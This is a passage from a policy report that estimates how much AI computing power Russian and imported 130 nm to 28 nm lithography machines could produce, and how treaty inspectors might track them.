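| North Korea | 10% | 9% |

India's chip subsidies are public and its press follows them closely, so a subsidized stepper program would be hard to miss. The same is true of South Korea and Taiwan, where companies announce even small equipment orders.

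Whether Iran has a working stepper is harder to judge. Its state media tend to publicise home-built technology. In June 2026, for example, Press TV's *Iran joins group of six countries capable of producing advanced cryogenic equipment* (2026) announced the country's progress in a heavily sanctioned field. A working stepper would be bigger news, so the lack of reports is some evidence that Iran doesn't have one. It is weaker evidence against an unfinished machine or one built for the military.

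North Korea publishes so little about its industry that even a thorough search would barely change the estimate of its lithography machines. Its entry should read "unknown" until inspectors or intelligence agencies provide better information. So should the entry for any state that nobody has searched properly, because entering "none" would set a baseline of zero machines without evidence.

| State | Type of machine or activity | Stage | Quality of evidence |
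|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Helium-atom beam (Lace) | Laboratory part | Good on funding; performance claims come mainly from the company |
| South Korea | EUV interference tool (ESOL) | Built, for resist research only | Fair; trade press and a company profile |
| South Korea | Laser writer, 400 nm class (state institute) | Working machine announced in 2021 | Limited; one announcement |
| South Korea | Maskless exposure machine (Philoptics) | Serial machine | Fair on orders; customers not named |
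| Austria | Maskless machine for chip packaging (EV Group) | On sale | Company claims |
| Iran | Desktop unit and other tools for sensors | Offered by local companies; use by a chipmaker unconfirmed | Weak; no measured results |
| Taiwan | Imported machines and some parts; research on a lensless stepper | Imports in production use; stepper at research stage | Strong on imports, weak on the research |
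| India | Imported ASML machines | Memorandum signed; factory under construction | Strong on import plans; fairly strong that no stepper program exists |
| Germany | Optics and lasers for ASML | Serial supply | Strong |
| North Korea | Unknown | Unknown | No basis for an entry |
| Soviet-era Belarus | Planar's 500 nm machine | Reached in 1992; prototype or serial unclear | Weak; one secondary source |
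| East Germany | Steppers and electron-beam machines (Carl Zeiss Jena) | Historical | Needs dates and resolutions from company records |

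## How much AI computing power a domestic stepper could produce

A 130 nm stepper that printed only AI chips for a year would produce about as much computing power as 90 to 200 Nvidia H100s. In 2025, the world's chip designers sold that much in under ten minutes on average. ZNTC hasn't published measured results for the 130 nm machine, so the estimate depends on several assumptions, but the output is small even when they are favourable.

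### From exposures to wafers

The number of wafers that one machine can finish is:

wafers a year = wafers an hour × hours in a year × availability / exposures per wafer

43 × 8,760 × 0.7 / 20 ≈ 13,200

The estimate uses 43 wafers an hour, the 350 nm machine's figure for 200 mm wafers, because ZNTC's promise of 100–140 for the 130 nm machine is still unproven. It also assumes 70% availability, meaning that the machine spends 70% of the year exposing wafers. That is probably high for a new design and low for a mature one.

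The 20 exposures per wafer are also an assumption, and a complex processor would need more. An accelerator that IBM made at 130 nm in 2003 had eight layers of metal wiring. Each wiring layer normally takes two exposures, one for the wires and one for the vertical connections, so the wiring would use 16 of the 20 exposures and leave four for the transistors. With 28 exposures per wafer, the machine would finish about 9,400 wafers. A factory could keep this machine near 20 exposures per wafer by printing the coarser layers on older steppers.

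Real factories may use far less of this capacity. Some reports name Mapper, a Moscow factory, as the first buyer of the 350 nm machine. Mapper processes up to 5,000 wafers a year, according to Dexter's *Россия запускает литографы в серию* (2026). Even if each wafer needed 20 exposures, this work would occupy the machine for about a quarter of the year.

### From wafers to transistors

The IBM-made chip was the CS301, which the British company ClearSpeed designed to speed up scientific calculations. *Floating Point Buoys ClearSpeed* (Halfhill, 2003) reports that it had 41 million transistors on 72 mm², or 0.57 million per mm². ClearSpeed's next 130 nm chip, the CSX600, had the same density, with 128 million transistors on a die 15 mm square, according to DV Hardware. Intel's Pentium 4, a desktop processor of the same generation, had about 0.4 million per mm².

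At 0.57 million transistors per mm², a 200 mm wafer holds about 18 billion transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, which would fill 4.5 wafers, so one stepper could print about 2,900 sets of that many transistors a year, before accounting for defects. At the Pentium 4's density, each set would fill 6.4 wafers, and the stepper could print about 2,100 sets a year.

Published scaling formulas differ widely on how much a circuit's area shrinks between 130 nm and 7 nm. *DeepScaleTool* (Sarangi and Baas, 2021) fits curves to Intel's data and gives a 755-fold reduction. Sarangi and Baas report that the older equations in *Scaling equations for the accurate prediction of CMOS device performance* (Stillmaker and Baas, 2017) give a factor of only 110, and they consider their own figure more accurate.

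Complete chips fit the older equations better in this case. Nvidia's A100, made at 7 nm, has 54 billion transistors on 826 mm², which is 115 times the density of the CS301. One likely reason is that complete chips contain memory and external connections, which shrink less than logic does. The densities of real chips are therefore a safer basis for the calculation. At 130 nm, an A100 would fill about three wafers with a factor of 110, but about 20 with a factor of 755.

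### From transistors to computing power

Transistors at 130 nm switch more slowly, so the 2,900 sets of transistors would do less work than 2,900 H100s. The CS301 ran at 200 MHz, while an H100 runs at about 1.8 GHz. If engineers could copy the H100's design exactly at 130 nm and run it at 200 MHz, each set would do about a ninth of the work of an H100. One stepper's yearly output would then equal about 330 H100s, before accounting for defects.

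Based on the CS301's own performance, a stepper could print enough chips in a year to match only about 150 H100s. The CS301 could perform 25.6 billion operations a second on 32-bit numbers. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion a second on the 16-bit numbers common in AI, so matching one H100 would take about 38,600 CS301s, or 88 wafers. Much of the gap between 150 and 330 comes from the number format, since a 16-bit multiplier needs far fewer transistors than a 32-bit one. A designer working at 130 nm today would probably achieve a figure between the two.

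Defects reduce both. If they fall at random, the share of working chips is:

yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

Assuming half a defect per square centimetre, about 70% of 72 mm² chips would work. If the 130 nm machine has the same 22 × 22 mm field as the 350 nm one, the largest possible chip would be 484 mm², and only 9% of chips that size would work. Designers can limit the loss with spare circuits, such as the eight spare processing elements in ClearSpeed's later CSX700 (McIntosh-Smith 2008), but small chips are safer. With small chips, about 60% of the wafer's area remains usable after a further loss at the edge, so one stepper would produce between 90 and 200 H100-equivalents a year.

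### Electricity

Smaller transistors also use less energy, although textbook rules exaggerate the saving. In classical scaling, energy per operation falls with the cube of the shrink, because capacitance falls in proportion to size and voltage does too, and energy depends on the square of the voltage. Sarangi and Baas explain that leakage current has stopped designers from lowering the voltage that fast. A better estimate takes the actual voltages:

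energy ratio = capacitance ratio × (voltage ratio)²

The H100 has about 173 times as many transistors per square millimetre as the CS301, so its features are about 13 times smaller in each direction. If capacitance scales with feature size, it is also about 13 times lower. The CS301 ran at 1.2 volts, and about 0.8 volts is a reasonable assumption for the H100. Switching energy is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so each switch at 130 nm would take 13 × (1.2 / 0.8)², or about 30, times as much energy. An H100 draws 700 watts, so the same design at 130 nm would need about 21 kW to do the same work.

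The CS301 would need more power. At a typical 1.8 watts each, the 38,600 chips would draw 70 kW, not counting external memory or cooling. One stepper's yearly output would therefore draw 4 MW with the H100's design, or about 6 MW with the CS301's. Real H100s would need less than 0.15 MW to provide the same computing power.

The best-known cost comparison, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also relied mainly on electricity use. *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020) estimated that chips made at 16 nm or below were at least ten times as cost-effective over three years as similar chips made with old technology. CSET's *AI Chips* attributes the gap to the energy that older transistors consume.

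The cost of making a chip changed much less between the newest nodes. CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* estimates the cost of a large chip at $233 at 7 nm and $238 at 5 nm. SemiWiki, a chip industry site, disputed CSET's depreciation method and found that CSET's capital costs diverged from its own at smaller nodes. The two estimates were similar at 90 nm, so the dispute mainly concerns the cost of new chips and does little to help the case for old ones.

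A rough calculation for 130 nm also suggests that a state would choose this route only if it couldn't get better chips. Each H100-equivalent would draw 21 to 70 kW, which would cost about $9,200 to $31,000 a year at an assumed 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. It would also take 67 to 148 wafers after losses. Even at a hypothetical $500 each, those wafers would cost $33,000 to $74,000. An H100 itself cost about $31,000 in 2025, based on the draft treaty's valuation of 16 for $500,000.

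### Memory and links between chips

An H100 also has 80 GB of fast memory in the same package. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, describes this high-bandwidth memory as perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production. A 130 nm factory could in principle make slower memory. If each cell has the standard area of eight 130 nm squares and cells cover about half the chip, 80 GB would fill about five 200 mm wafers. That adds little to the 67 or more wafers needed for the processors, but memory requires a different manufacturing process, which must build a capacitor in every cell.

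Connecting the processors is harder. AI training consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which a chip does in square blocks that fit in its own memory. The CS301 had 384 KB, enough for three blocks of 181 × 181 numbers at four bytes each. Larger blocks mean less traffic, because the chip uses each number more often before it has to fetch another:

bytes fetched per operation ≈ 4 / block width

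At full speed, the chip would therefore fetch about 0.6 GB a second. Its connection to outside memory carried 1.6 GB a second each way, so a single chip could run without waiting for data.

A large group of CS301 chips couldn't receive data fast enough through ClearSpeed's links. Designers could chain up to 16 of the chips through ports that carried 0.8 GB a second, but if all 16 received their data through one port, they would need about 9 GB a second. ClearSpeed had demonstrated eight chips working together. One stepper would produce about 3.5 million chips of this size a year, and a training run would have to divide its work among them and combine the results continually. Modern network equipment would help, but the state would have to buy or build it, and it would add to the electricity bill.

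### Which input matters most

The table starts from the higher estimate of 200 H100-equivalents a year and changes one input at a time. The ranges are judgements, except for the upper end of the hourly output range, which is the figure ZNTC promised.

| Input | Value used | Basis | Plausible range | H100-equivalents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers an hour | 43 | Offer for the 350 nm machine | 43–140 | 200–640 |
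| Availability | 70% | Assumed | 50–90% | 140–250 |
| Exposures per wafer | 20 | Assumed | 15–30 | 130–260 |
| Million transistors per mm² | 0.57 | Two ClearSpeed chips | 0.4–0.57 | 140–200 |
| Usable share of the wafer | 60% | Assumed | 30–80% | 100–260 |
| Clock frequency | 200 MHz | CS301 | 200–500 MHz | 200–490 |
| Work per transistor in each clock cycle | H100's | Nvidia's ratings | CS301's to H100's | 90–200 |

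For a 130 nm machine, the result depends most on hourly output and next on clock frequency, because the CS301's 200 MHz was partly a design choice. The CS301 used less than 0.04 watts per mm². *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019) found that processors at most nodes used 1.2 to 1.8 watts per mm², so a designer willing to use more electricity could run the chip faster.

One stepper would produce about 15 H100-equivalents a year if every input took its least favourable value, and about 3,700 if every input took its most favourable. The higher figure requires a machine that processes 140 wafers of 200 mm an hour and almost never stops, and a chip as efficient as Nvidia's running at 500 MHz, so it is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

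### Output from 15 to 25 machines

Konstantin Lapotko estimates that Russia needs 15 to 25 machines by 2030–2032, allowing for wear on existing equipment and plans to expand production lines. CNews also quotes him as putting the number of imported machines of a similar class already in the country at 25 to 40. He expects the new machines to make chips for cars, power equipment, industrial controllers, communications and "special systems". AI accelerators would compete with all of these uses for wafers.

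If all 25 machines made only AI chips, they would produce between 2,200 and 5,000 H100-equivalents a year. Fifteen machines would produce between 1,300 and 3,000.

World output is thousands of times larger. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*. Dividing 20 million by 3.3 gives about 6 million at the end of 2024, so sales in 2025 were about 14 million. The true figure is probably a little higher, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* covers only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

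At that rate, the world's designers sold 5,000 H100-equivalents about every three hours. The 25 Russian machines would have added less than 0.04% to the year's output. Adding 40 imported machines at the same speed would raise the total to about 13,000 H100-equivalents, or eight hours of world sales. Even at the ceiling of 3,700 H100-equivalents per machine, the 25 machines would have added less than 1%. If world capacity kept growing at the same pace in 2026, these shares would fall by more than two-thirds.

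Domestic steppers also could not realistically produce enough chips to match a single large AI cluster. xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in early 2025, used 200,000 AI chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). If those were all H100s, 25 steppers would need about 40 years to produce the same computing power, and the chips they made would draw more than 4 GW.

### The same machines at 65 nm and 28 nm

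The node matters more than any input in the earlier table. Electronic Design's *Math Accelerator Puts Supercomputer Inside PC* lists the 130 nm CSX600 at about 10 watts and 250 MHz. The 90 nm CSX700 ran at the same frequency within a 10-watt limit, but had 192 processing elements instead of 96. The 90 nm machine that Russia plans next would therefore roughly double the computing power per watt. It would also fit about twice as many transistors on a wafer. Neither gain would make 25 machines significant.

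At 65 nm the gain is larger but harder to measure, because designs of the same generation differed so much. Olofsson describes an accelerator with 40 million transistors on 11.5 mm² that could perform 32 billion operations a second. He compares it with an 80-core 65 nm chip that had 100 million transistors on 275 mm² and performed a trillion operations a second. An inspector who knew only their transistor density would have ranked the two chips in the wrong order. Olofsson's chip was almost ten times as dense, but the 80-core chip did about 30% more work per square millimetre, though it ran at over three times the clock frequency and used far more power.

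The next table keeps the Russian machine's speed of 43 wafers of 200 mm an hour, to show mainly the effect of the node. Finer chips need more exposures, and their exposure counts are assumptions. Nvidia's GM200, a 2015 graphics processor with 8 billion transistors on 601 mm², represents 28 nm. The lower output figures use each chip's own performance, and the higher ones assume the H100's design at that chip's density and clock frequency. The power figures assume 1.0 volt at 65 and 28 nm.

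| | 130 nm | 65 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference chip | ClearSpeed CS301 | Olofsson's accelerator | Nvidia GM200 |
| Million transistors per mm² | 0.57 | 3.5 | 13 |
| Clock frequency | 200 MHz | 1 GHz | 1 GHz |
| Exposures per wafer | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| H100-equivalents per machine a year | 90–200 | 470–4,000 | 1,300–11,000 |
| Power per H100-equivalent, H100 design | 21 kW | 6 kW | 3 kW |
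| Output of 25 machines as a share of 2025 world sales | 0.02–0.04% | 0.08–0.7% | 0.2–2% |

At 65 nm, 25 machines could produce from about 12,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents a year. The lower estimate is more realistic for a country without Nvidia's design experience. The upper estimate is less than 1% of world sales, but it is half the number of chips in Colossus, and a state could use them all on one project. Running that many would take about 600 MW.

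A 28 nm program could add significantly to the world's AI computing power if its machines were also fast. A commercial scanner processes 200 wafers of 300 mm an hour, about ten times the Russian stepper's output by area. At that speed, 25 machines would process about 64,000 wafers a month, somewhat more than the factory planned at Dholera in India. They could produce between 330,000 and 3 million H100-equivalents a year, or 2% to 22% of sales in 2025. The higher figure again assumes a chip as well designed as the H100, with enough memory to match.

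Electricity would no longer rule out such chips. *From LLM to Silicon* (2026) simulated AI chips for running a language model on a device. Its 28 nm version performed 9,744 billion operations a second on 3.8 watts, and its 3 nm version 466,364 billion on 51 watts. The 3 nm chip did only 3.5 times as much work per watt, close to the fourfold gap between 28 nm and the H100 in the table. But it did 262 times as much work per square millimetre. The 28 nm chip covered 3,545 mm², about four times the largest field a commercial scanner can expose. The software was designing for a low-power device, so the area figures are a poor guide to data-centre chips.

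A domestic program therefore starts to matter for AI computing somewhere between 65 nm and 28 nm, and only if its machines are much faster than the Russian ones. An inspector who sees a program move to immersion optics, 300 mm wafers or more than 100 wafers an hour should redo the calculation.

### Measured against the treaty's limits

A stepper's output can be compared with treaty limits as well as with world output. Chips made with a single 130 nm stepper could in theory reach the limits in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which are 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities and 10^24 operations for a training run.

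One machine would take one to two months to print chips equivalent to 16 H100s. The chips it printed in a year, running at 30% of their peak speed, would take six to fourteen months to perform 10^24 operations. The 30% figure is reasonable for a well-run cluster of modern chips, but 5% might be more realistic for millions of slow chips with weak links between them. The same computation would then take three to seven years.

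Inspectors who could enter a state's factories would find it hard to miss such an attempt. The state would have to divert a stepper's entire output to one kind of chip, package about 3.5 million of them, and supply 4 to 6 MW to a building full of circuit boards. Using several steppers would shorten the run but multiply all of these signs. For 130 nm machines, inspectors would therefore learn more about AI computing from a declaration of what each factory prints, checked against its wafer purchases, than from a precise overlay figure.

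## Other ways older lithography machines could contribute to AI chips

A 130 nm stepper printing whole processors could add only 90 to 200 H100-equivalents a year. The best argument for tracking such machines anyway is that an AI chip needs more than fine transistors. An old stepper can print the wiring that joins a processor to its memory, because that wiring is relatively coarse. Multi-patterning can produce finer lines than a machine prints in one exposure. Some experimental chips do AI arithmetic with large transistors or with light. A state that builds its own steppers also gains skills that could keep better, imported machines running.

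### Joining processors to memory

An H100 package contains an 814 mm² processor die (a single cut piece of silicon) and several stacks of fast memory. Each stack exchanges data with the processor over 1,024 wires, far more than an ordinary circuit board has room for. TSMC therefore sets the processor and memory stacks side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin slab with wiring but no transistors. Copper-filled holes through the slab carry power and signals down to the rest of the package. A cheaper design replaces the silicon slab with redistribution layers, which are films of copper wiring and polymer.

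The number of wires determines how fine they must be. If they leave a memory stack in one layer, across 6 mm of its edge, each wire has:

6 mm / 1,024 ≈ 5.9 micrometres

That allows about 3 micrometres for the wire and 3 for the gap beside it. Designers also need room for control signals and grounded wires, so real packages use finer wiring. Wires are typically about 2 micrometres wide in redistribution layers and can be as narrow as 0.4 micrometres on silicon interposers.

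The Progress STP-350 prints features of 0.35 micrometres, so it could print all of this wiring, and the 130 nm prototype would add little. Focus is a more serious limit. A lens keeps an image sharp only over a certain depth:

depth of focus ≈ wavelength / NA²

With an estimated NA of 0.44 to 0.57, Russia's STP-350 has a depth of focus of about 1.1 to 1.8 micrometres. The films in redistribution layers can be several micrometres thick and can warp the wafer, so packaging factories usually choose steppers with a lower NA. Silicon interposers are flatter and suit the STP-350 better. An interposer for an H100-class chip covers roughly 2,000 mm², so the factory would have to join at least five of the stepper's 484 mm² fields. A 40 nm error at the joins would be tolerable for wires 400 nm wide.

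One stepper could produce many interposers because each needs few layers. If each wafer takes 10 exposures, and speed and availability are the same as in the earlier estimate, the stepper would finish about 26,400 wafers a year. About nine interposers fit on each 200 mm wafer. If four-fifths of them worked, the stepper would supply enough for about 190,000 packages a year, nearly as many as there are chips in xAI's Colossus. That is roughly a thousand times what a stepper could contribute by printing processors at 130 nm.

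But an interposer can only contribute to an AI chip if there are advanced dies to put on it. According to Kommersant's *Сборка суверенитета*, Russia still mostly doesn't make the most complex processor dies or the main kinds of memory chip. Buying finished accelerators wouldn't help, because their dies are already packaged. CNews obtained the strategy of the United Microelectronics Company (OMK), a planned merger of Russia's main chipmakers. The strategy includes a factory for package substrates, due in 2031. A substrate is the coarser layer of wiring beneath an interposer, so the plan alone doesn't show that Russia will make interposers.

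The risk for a treaty is that a state obtains unpackaged dies from a foreign factory and packages them at home, out of inspectors' sight. Controlling steppers would do little to prevent this, because refurbished machines of the same class are cheap and several companies sell maskless machines for packaging. Inspectors would do better to count dies at the factory that makes them, before the wafers are cut.

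### Finer patterns from a dry 193 nm machine

Intel's 45 nm processors, which went on sale in 2007, are a good precedent for getting more out of dry lithography. Intel printed them with dry 193 nm scanners, using double patterning where it needed the finest features. A 130 nm stepper with the same wavelength might therefore seem only a few process steps away from making useful AI chips.

The simplest method, interleaving two sets of lines, could turn 130 nm lines and gaps into 65 nm ones. The result depends on overlay:

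| Overlay error | Alternating gaps | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 nm | 25 and 105 nm | Traditional allowance for a 130 nm process |
| 25 nm | 40 and 90 nm | Nikon's current i-line stepper |
| 4 nm | 61 and 69 nm | Canon's claim for its new dry 193 nm scanner |

Only the scanner comes close to what a 65 nm process needs, so whether this method can work depends largely on the Russian prototype's overlay, which is still unpublished.

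A second method avoids most of the overlay problem. The factory prints one set of lines and deposits a thin film over them. It then etches the film away everywhere except on the lines' sides, and removes the original lines. The remaining film forms twice as many lines, and their positions depend on the first exposure and the film's thickness. Repeating the process doubles the number again, which would shrink 130 nm lines to about 32 nm.

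This produces only long parallel lines, which the factory must cut into the shapes of a circuit. Each cut must remove part of one line without damaging its neighbour. With 32 nm lines and gaps, a cut aimed at the centre of a line can miss by at most about 16 nm, even if its size is perfect. The cut must also be about 65 nm wide, half the smallest feature the stepper is meant to print. Overlay and resolution therefore limit this method too, although they affect the cuts rather than the lines.

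Etching and deposition add their own errors. If the film is 5 nm too thick on one side of the wafer, every line there is 5 nm too wide. Each step also ruins some chips. If 98% survive each exposure and the etching that follows, 67% remain after 20 exposures and 40% after 45.

The possible gain is modest. If a 130 nm stepper could make 65 nm chips by exposing the dense layers twice, each wafer would need 45 exposures instead of 30. Scaling the earlier 65 nm estimate accordingly gives about 310 to 2,700 H100-equivalents per machine a year, before accounting for the extra chips lost. Twenty-five machines would supply less than 0.5% of world AI chip sales in 2025.

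Dmitry Pshichenko told CNews that the main question for 90 nm was whether Russia had the masks, materials, design software and skilled people, rather than the lithography machine. These other requirements matter even more for multi-patterning, because the factory must divide each dense layer among several masks and measure the result after every pass. Orders for film-deposition tools and measuring instruments would be an early sign that a factory was attempting multi-patterning.

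### Analog and photonic accelerators

Digital chips benefit from small transistors because each multiplication uses thousands of them, whereas an analog chip can multiply with a single component. If the component's conductance stores one number and the voltage across it represents another, the current through it is their product. Connecting many of these components to one wire adds up the products. Most AI arithmetic consists of such sums, so an analog chip made on an old process can be very efficient.

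In 2023 a group at Tsinghua University in Beijing described one example, called ACCEL, in *Nature*. Light from an image passes through a patterned plate that bends and combines it. Detectors turn the resulting light into electric currents, and an analog chip made on a 180 nm process combines the currents to classify the image. The group measured 85.5% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. ACCEL reached 82.0% when sorting photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection, into three categories.

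The group calculated a speed of 4.6 quadrillion operations a second. A registry that used only that number would overstate ACCEL's usefulness for training AI, counting each chip as nearly five H100s. More than 99% of those operations happen as light crosses the plate, whose pattern stays the same for every image. Training a model means changing its weights (the numbers it multiplies by) after every step, so ACCEL's fast part can't do it. Data in a computer would also have to be converted to light before the plate could process it, which takes time and energy that a camera image doesn't require.

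NeuRRAM, which Wan and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2022, is a more flexible chip made with a 130 nm process that stores weights in about three million cells whose resistance can change. Wan and colleagues reported 99.0% accuracy on handwritten digits and 85.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. They trained the networks on conventional computers and wrote the weights into the chip. With two cells for each weight, NeuRRAM holds about 1.5 million weights, so a model with 100 billion would need about 67,000 chips. Training such a model on these chips would require rewriting every cell many times, but the cells take several pulses to set accurately and wear out with use. Noise in the currents also adds errors, which can build up over the many layers of a large model.

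Photonic chips, which guide light through channels in silicon, also suit old machines. The channels are usually around 450 nm wide because the wavelength of the light sets their size, so a finer stepper would bring little benefit. For the same reason, the parts that control the light are often tens of micrometres long or more, so fewer fit on a chip. In May 2026 Skoltech (2026), a Moscow research university, began taking applications for Russia's first contract run of photonic chips on silicon, with several customers sharing each wafer. Such a service will help researchers test designs, but it is far from producing AI accelerators.

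Analog and photonic chips may well be useful for small, fixed jobs, such as recognising objects in a camera. A registry should not convert their advertised operations into H100-equivalents unless the maker has shown that the chips can train or run a large model.

### The imported machines in Russia

CNews published Konstantin Lapotko's estimate of 25 to 40 imported lithography machines in the 130 nm class, which is the only total available. He didn't list models or locations, so the number is a starting point for a baseline rather than a count.

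Much of the older equipment is near the end of its life. At the factories of Element, the holding company that owns the chipmaker Mikron, over 60% of the chipmaking equipment dates from before 2000, according to CNews' *В главном микроэлектронном холдинге страны 60% оборудования старше 25 лет* (2026). Of that equipment, 43% dates from before 1990, so about a quarter of the total is more than 35 years old.

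The other large user is NM-Tech, which took over the bankrupt Angstrem-T factory in Zelenograd, including its second-hand equipment from the American chipmaker AMD. According to *В России запустят крупную фабрику мощностью 15 тыс. пластин в месяц* (2026), from the technology site iXBT, NM-Tech plans to process 15,000 wafers of 200 mm a month there by 2028. The company says it has mastered 250 and 130 nm processes and is developing one for 90 nm. If the factory reached that target and made only 130 nm AI chips, it would produce about 1,200 to 2,700 H100-equivalents a year. Imported machines of this class are therefore no more significant for AI than Russian ones.

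A third factory may be on the way at Alabuga, a special economic zone in Tatarstan. One of CNews' sources said ASML lithography machines had already arrived, while another confirmed only that the project had considered using them. Alabuga has also advertised for an engineer to commission a chip production line, and the advertisement names ASML equipment. This is good evidence of a project but doesn't prove the machines have arrived.

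A registry entry needs a machine's full model number, because machines in the same series can differ widely in resolution. Russian factories are known to use ASML's PAS 5500 series. According to Tom's Hardware's *Russia bypasses sanctions and obtains spare parts*, the PAS 5500/100D has a resolution of 400 nm, while the PAS 5500/1150C, which uses 193 nm light, reaches 90 nm. An entry that listed only "ASML PAS 5500" could therefore describe a machine with coarser resolution than the Progress STP-350 or finer resolution than the 130 nm prototype.

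### Spare parts and repairs

Russian companies have kept buying parts for these machines despite sanctions. *Russia is importing ASML equipment in parts to produce microchips* (2024), published by the Ukrainian news site Ekonomichna Pravda, traced the trade through customs declarations. One importer, AK Microtech, came under sanctions in July 2023. Another, Krafttek, began declaring ASML equipment in August and had imported $1.8 million worth by the end of the year. The goods were about 20 years old, and the news site found similar parts for sale on eBay.

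The Dutch newspaper Trouw counted at least 170 purchases of parts between February 2022 and December 2023, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian firms bought Dutch microchip making machine parts via China* (2024). Reuters couldn't verify the report independently, and ASML said it had sent nothing to Russia in recent years (*Russian firms bought spare parts for 25-year-old ASML machines, says newspaper Trouw*, 2024). ASML's statement is compatible with Trouw's account that traders bought the parts through Chinese middlemen. For 25 to 40 machines, 170 purchases is about two to four per machine a year. That rate looks more like repairing machines than assembling extra ones, though the total doesn't show what each purchase contained.

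There are plenty of old machines to take parts from. According to *Revitalization through refurbishment* (Powers, 2023), about 95% of the lithography systems ASML had sold over 30 years were still in use, more than 5,000 machines in all. Cutting off this supply would require many owners and dealers outside ASML's control to cooperate.

The domestic stepper program could reduce the need for foreign parts, most clearly for lasers. A 193 nm laser that fires 4,000 pulses a second for a third of the time produces about 40 billion pulses a year, enough to wear out a typical laser chamber. Lassard, which built the lasers for ZNTC's prototype, might be able to supply replacements. These would have to match the original laser's pulse energy, spectrum and timing signals. A 193 nm laser also wouldn't help the many imported machines that use 248 nm light. ZNTC's lens-testing bench could identify a damaged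 lens in an imported machine, but replacing the lens would be much harder because Russia reportedly has difficulty processing the quartz.

Even partial success could add more output than new steppers do. Suppose better repairs raised the availability of the imported machines from 50% to 70%:

25 to 40 machines × (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.7 ≈ 7 to 11 extra machines

Machines of the PAS 5500's generation can often expose about a hundred 200 mm wafers an hour, compared with the 43 assumed for the Russian prototype. At that speed, the improvement would add as much output as 17 to 27 Russian steppers, about as many as Lapotko thinks the country needs. The 50% starting point is an assumption, but the calculation shows why service skills could matter more than new steppers for ordinary chips.

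The skills engineers gain on older machines would matter for AI only if they carried over to immersion scanners, which have faster stages, much tighter control of the optics and a water system to maintain. These scanners also depend on the maker's software. Work on a PAS 5500 would prepare engineers for part of what immersion scanners require.

### Plans for 28 nm production

Russian factories can make chips down to 90 nm, according to CNews' *В России создадут САПР для проектирования чипов 28 нм* (2026). NM-Tech is building a second plant in Zelenograd, FAB-300, for 28 nm chips on 300 mm wafers. The 28 nm process needs immersion scanners, which the planned domestic machine for 90 nm couldn't replace, so FAB-300 will depend on imports.

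The target dates have moved back repeatedly:

| Date of report | Target |
|---|---|
| May 2024, citing earlier plans | 28 nm production by 2027 and 14 nm by 2030 |
| April 2025 | First 28 nm plants between 2028 and 2030; server processors by 2031 |
| May 2026 | A 28 nm plant in Tatarstan five years after it finds funding |
| October 2026 | A 300 mm plant for chips down to 14 nm, complete by 2036 |

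TrendForce reported the earliest targets. The 2025 dates come from a manager at the Russian processor designer MCST, quoted in Notebookcheck's *Russia aims for homegrown 28 nm chips by 2030*. The target for 14 nm has slipped by about six years.

The Tatarstan plant, called Volga, shows that a detailed plan may have little money or staff behind it. CNews' *«Элемент» строит современный завод по производству чипов 55-40 нм* (2026) describes a 41-hectare site, a product list agreed with Russian design companies and four possible technology suppliers in China. Volga would start with 55–40 nm chips and reach serial production at 28 nm in its fifth year. But in May 2026 its director said the project had no funding, and the company had a staff of three.

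Money constrains the whole program. *В России появится завод по производству 14-нанометровых процессоров* (2026), also from iXBT, reports that OMK's strategy allocates 1.03 trillion roubles to production capacity up to 2036. One industry source put the cost of a 14 nm plant at about $10 billion (some 825 billion roubles), and Volga's director estimated that a 28 nm plant would cost 750 billion roubles. OMK couldn't afford both, even if it spent nothing on its existing factories. NM-Tech alone has obligations of 173 billion roubles that are to be covered under the strategy, according to CNews' *Россия заработает 2,56 триллиона на своих чипах* (2026). The three groups that will form OMK together earn about 43 billion roubles a year.

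NM-Tech also pledged hundreds of tools, including ASML lithography systems, as security for a new loan. Dexter suggests that the money may go to the 28 nm plant.

If a 28 nm plant did open, it would matter more for AI than all the domestic steppers. In a demand model obtained by CNews, the state-controlled bank Sberbank estimates that Russia's chip consumption in 2025 is equivalent to 0.8–1.0 million 200 mm wafers, 15% of them at 28 nm. A plant that met the 28 nm demand would process about 5,000 300 mm wafers a month. If it made only AI chips, it would produce about 27,000 to 230,000 H100-equivalents a year, based on the earlier estimates for 28 nm, or 0.2% to 1.6% of world sales in 2025. The upper figure assumes a chip as well designed as Nvidia's. Twenty-five Russian 130 nm steppers would produce at most 5,000 H100-equivalents a year.

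Such a plant would need few scanners. At 40 exposures per wafer, 5,000 wafers a month require 200,000 exposures, which two commercial scanners could provide if each processed 200 wafers an hour and was available 70% of the time. A real factory would want spares and could print its coarser layers on older machines. Omitting two or three immersion scanners from a registry would therefore be a worse mistake than omitting every Russian stepper.

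Buying the scanners may be difficult but not impossible. ASML's *Refurbished systems* lists early models from its TWINSCAN NXT series of immersion scanners, so a second-hand market exists. C4ADS (2025), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that a used Applied Materials etching machine had probably reached NM-Tech through intermediaries, with help from Taiwanese companies. Chinese suppliers are another source of chipmaking tools. According to CNews, an Element subsidiary has already delivered more than 100 pieces of Chinese chipmaking equipment across Russia.

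Successful imports could also weaken the domestic program. Alexei Boiko asks on MForum.ru whether a plant full of foreign equipment would make companies less interested in developing Russian machines, though he thinks regulation could counter this. If a state stops building its own steppers, the reason may therefore be that it can buy better equipment abroad.

### Ranking the routes

The table ranks the routes by their likely effect on AI computing over the next ten years. The warning times are judgements about how long inspectors would have between the first visible sign and the first useful output.

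| Rank by effect | Route | Likely effect | Warning time | First visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
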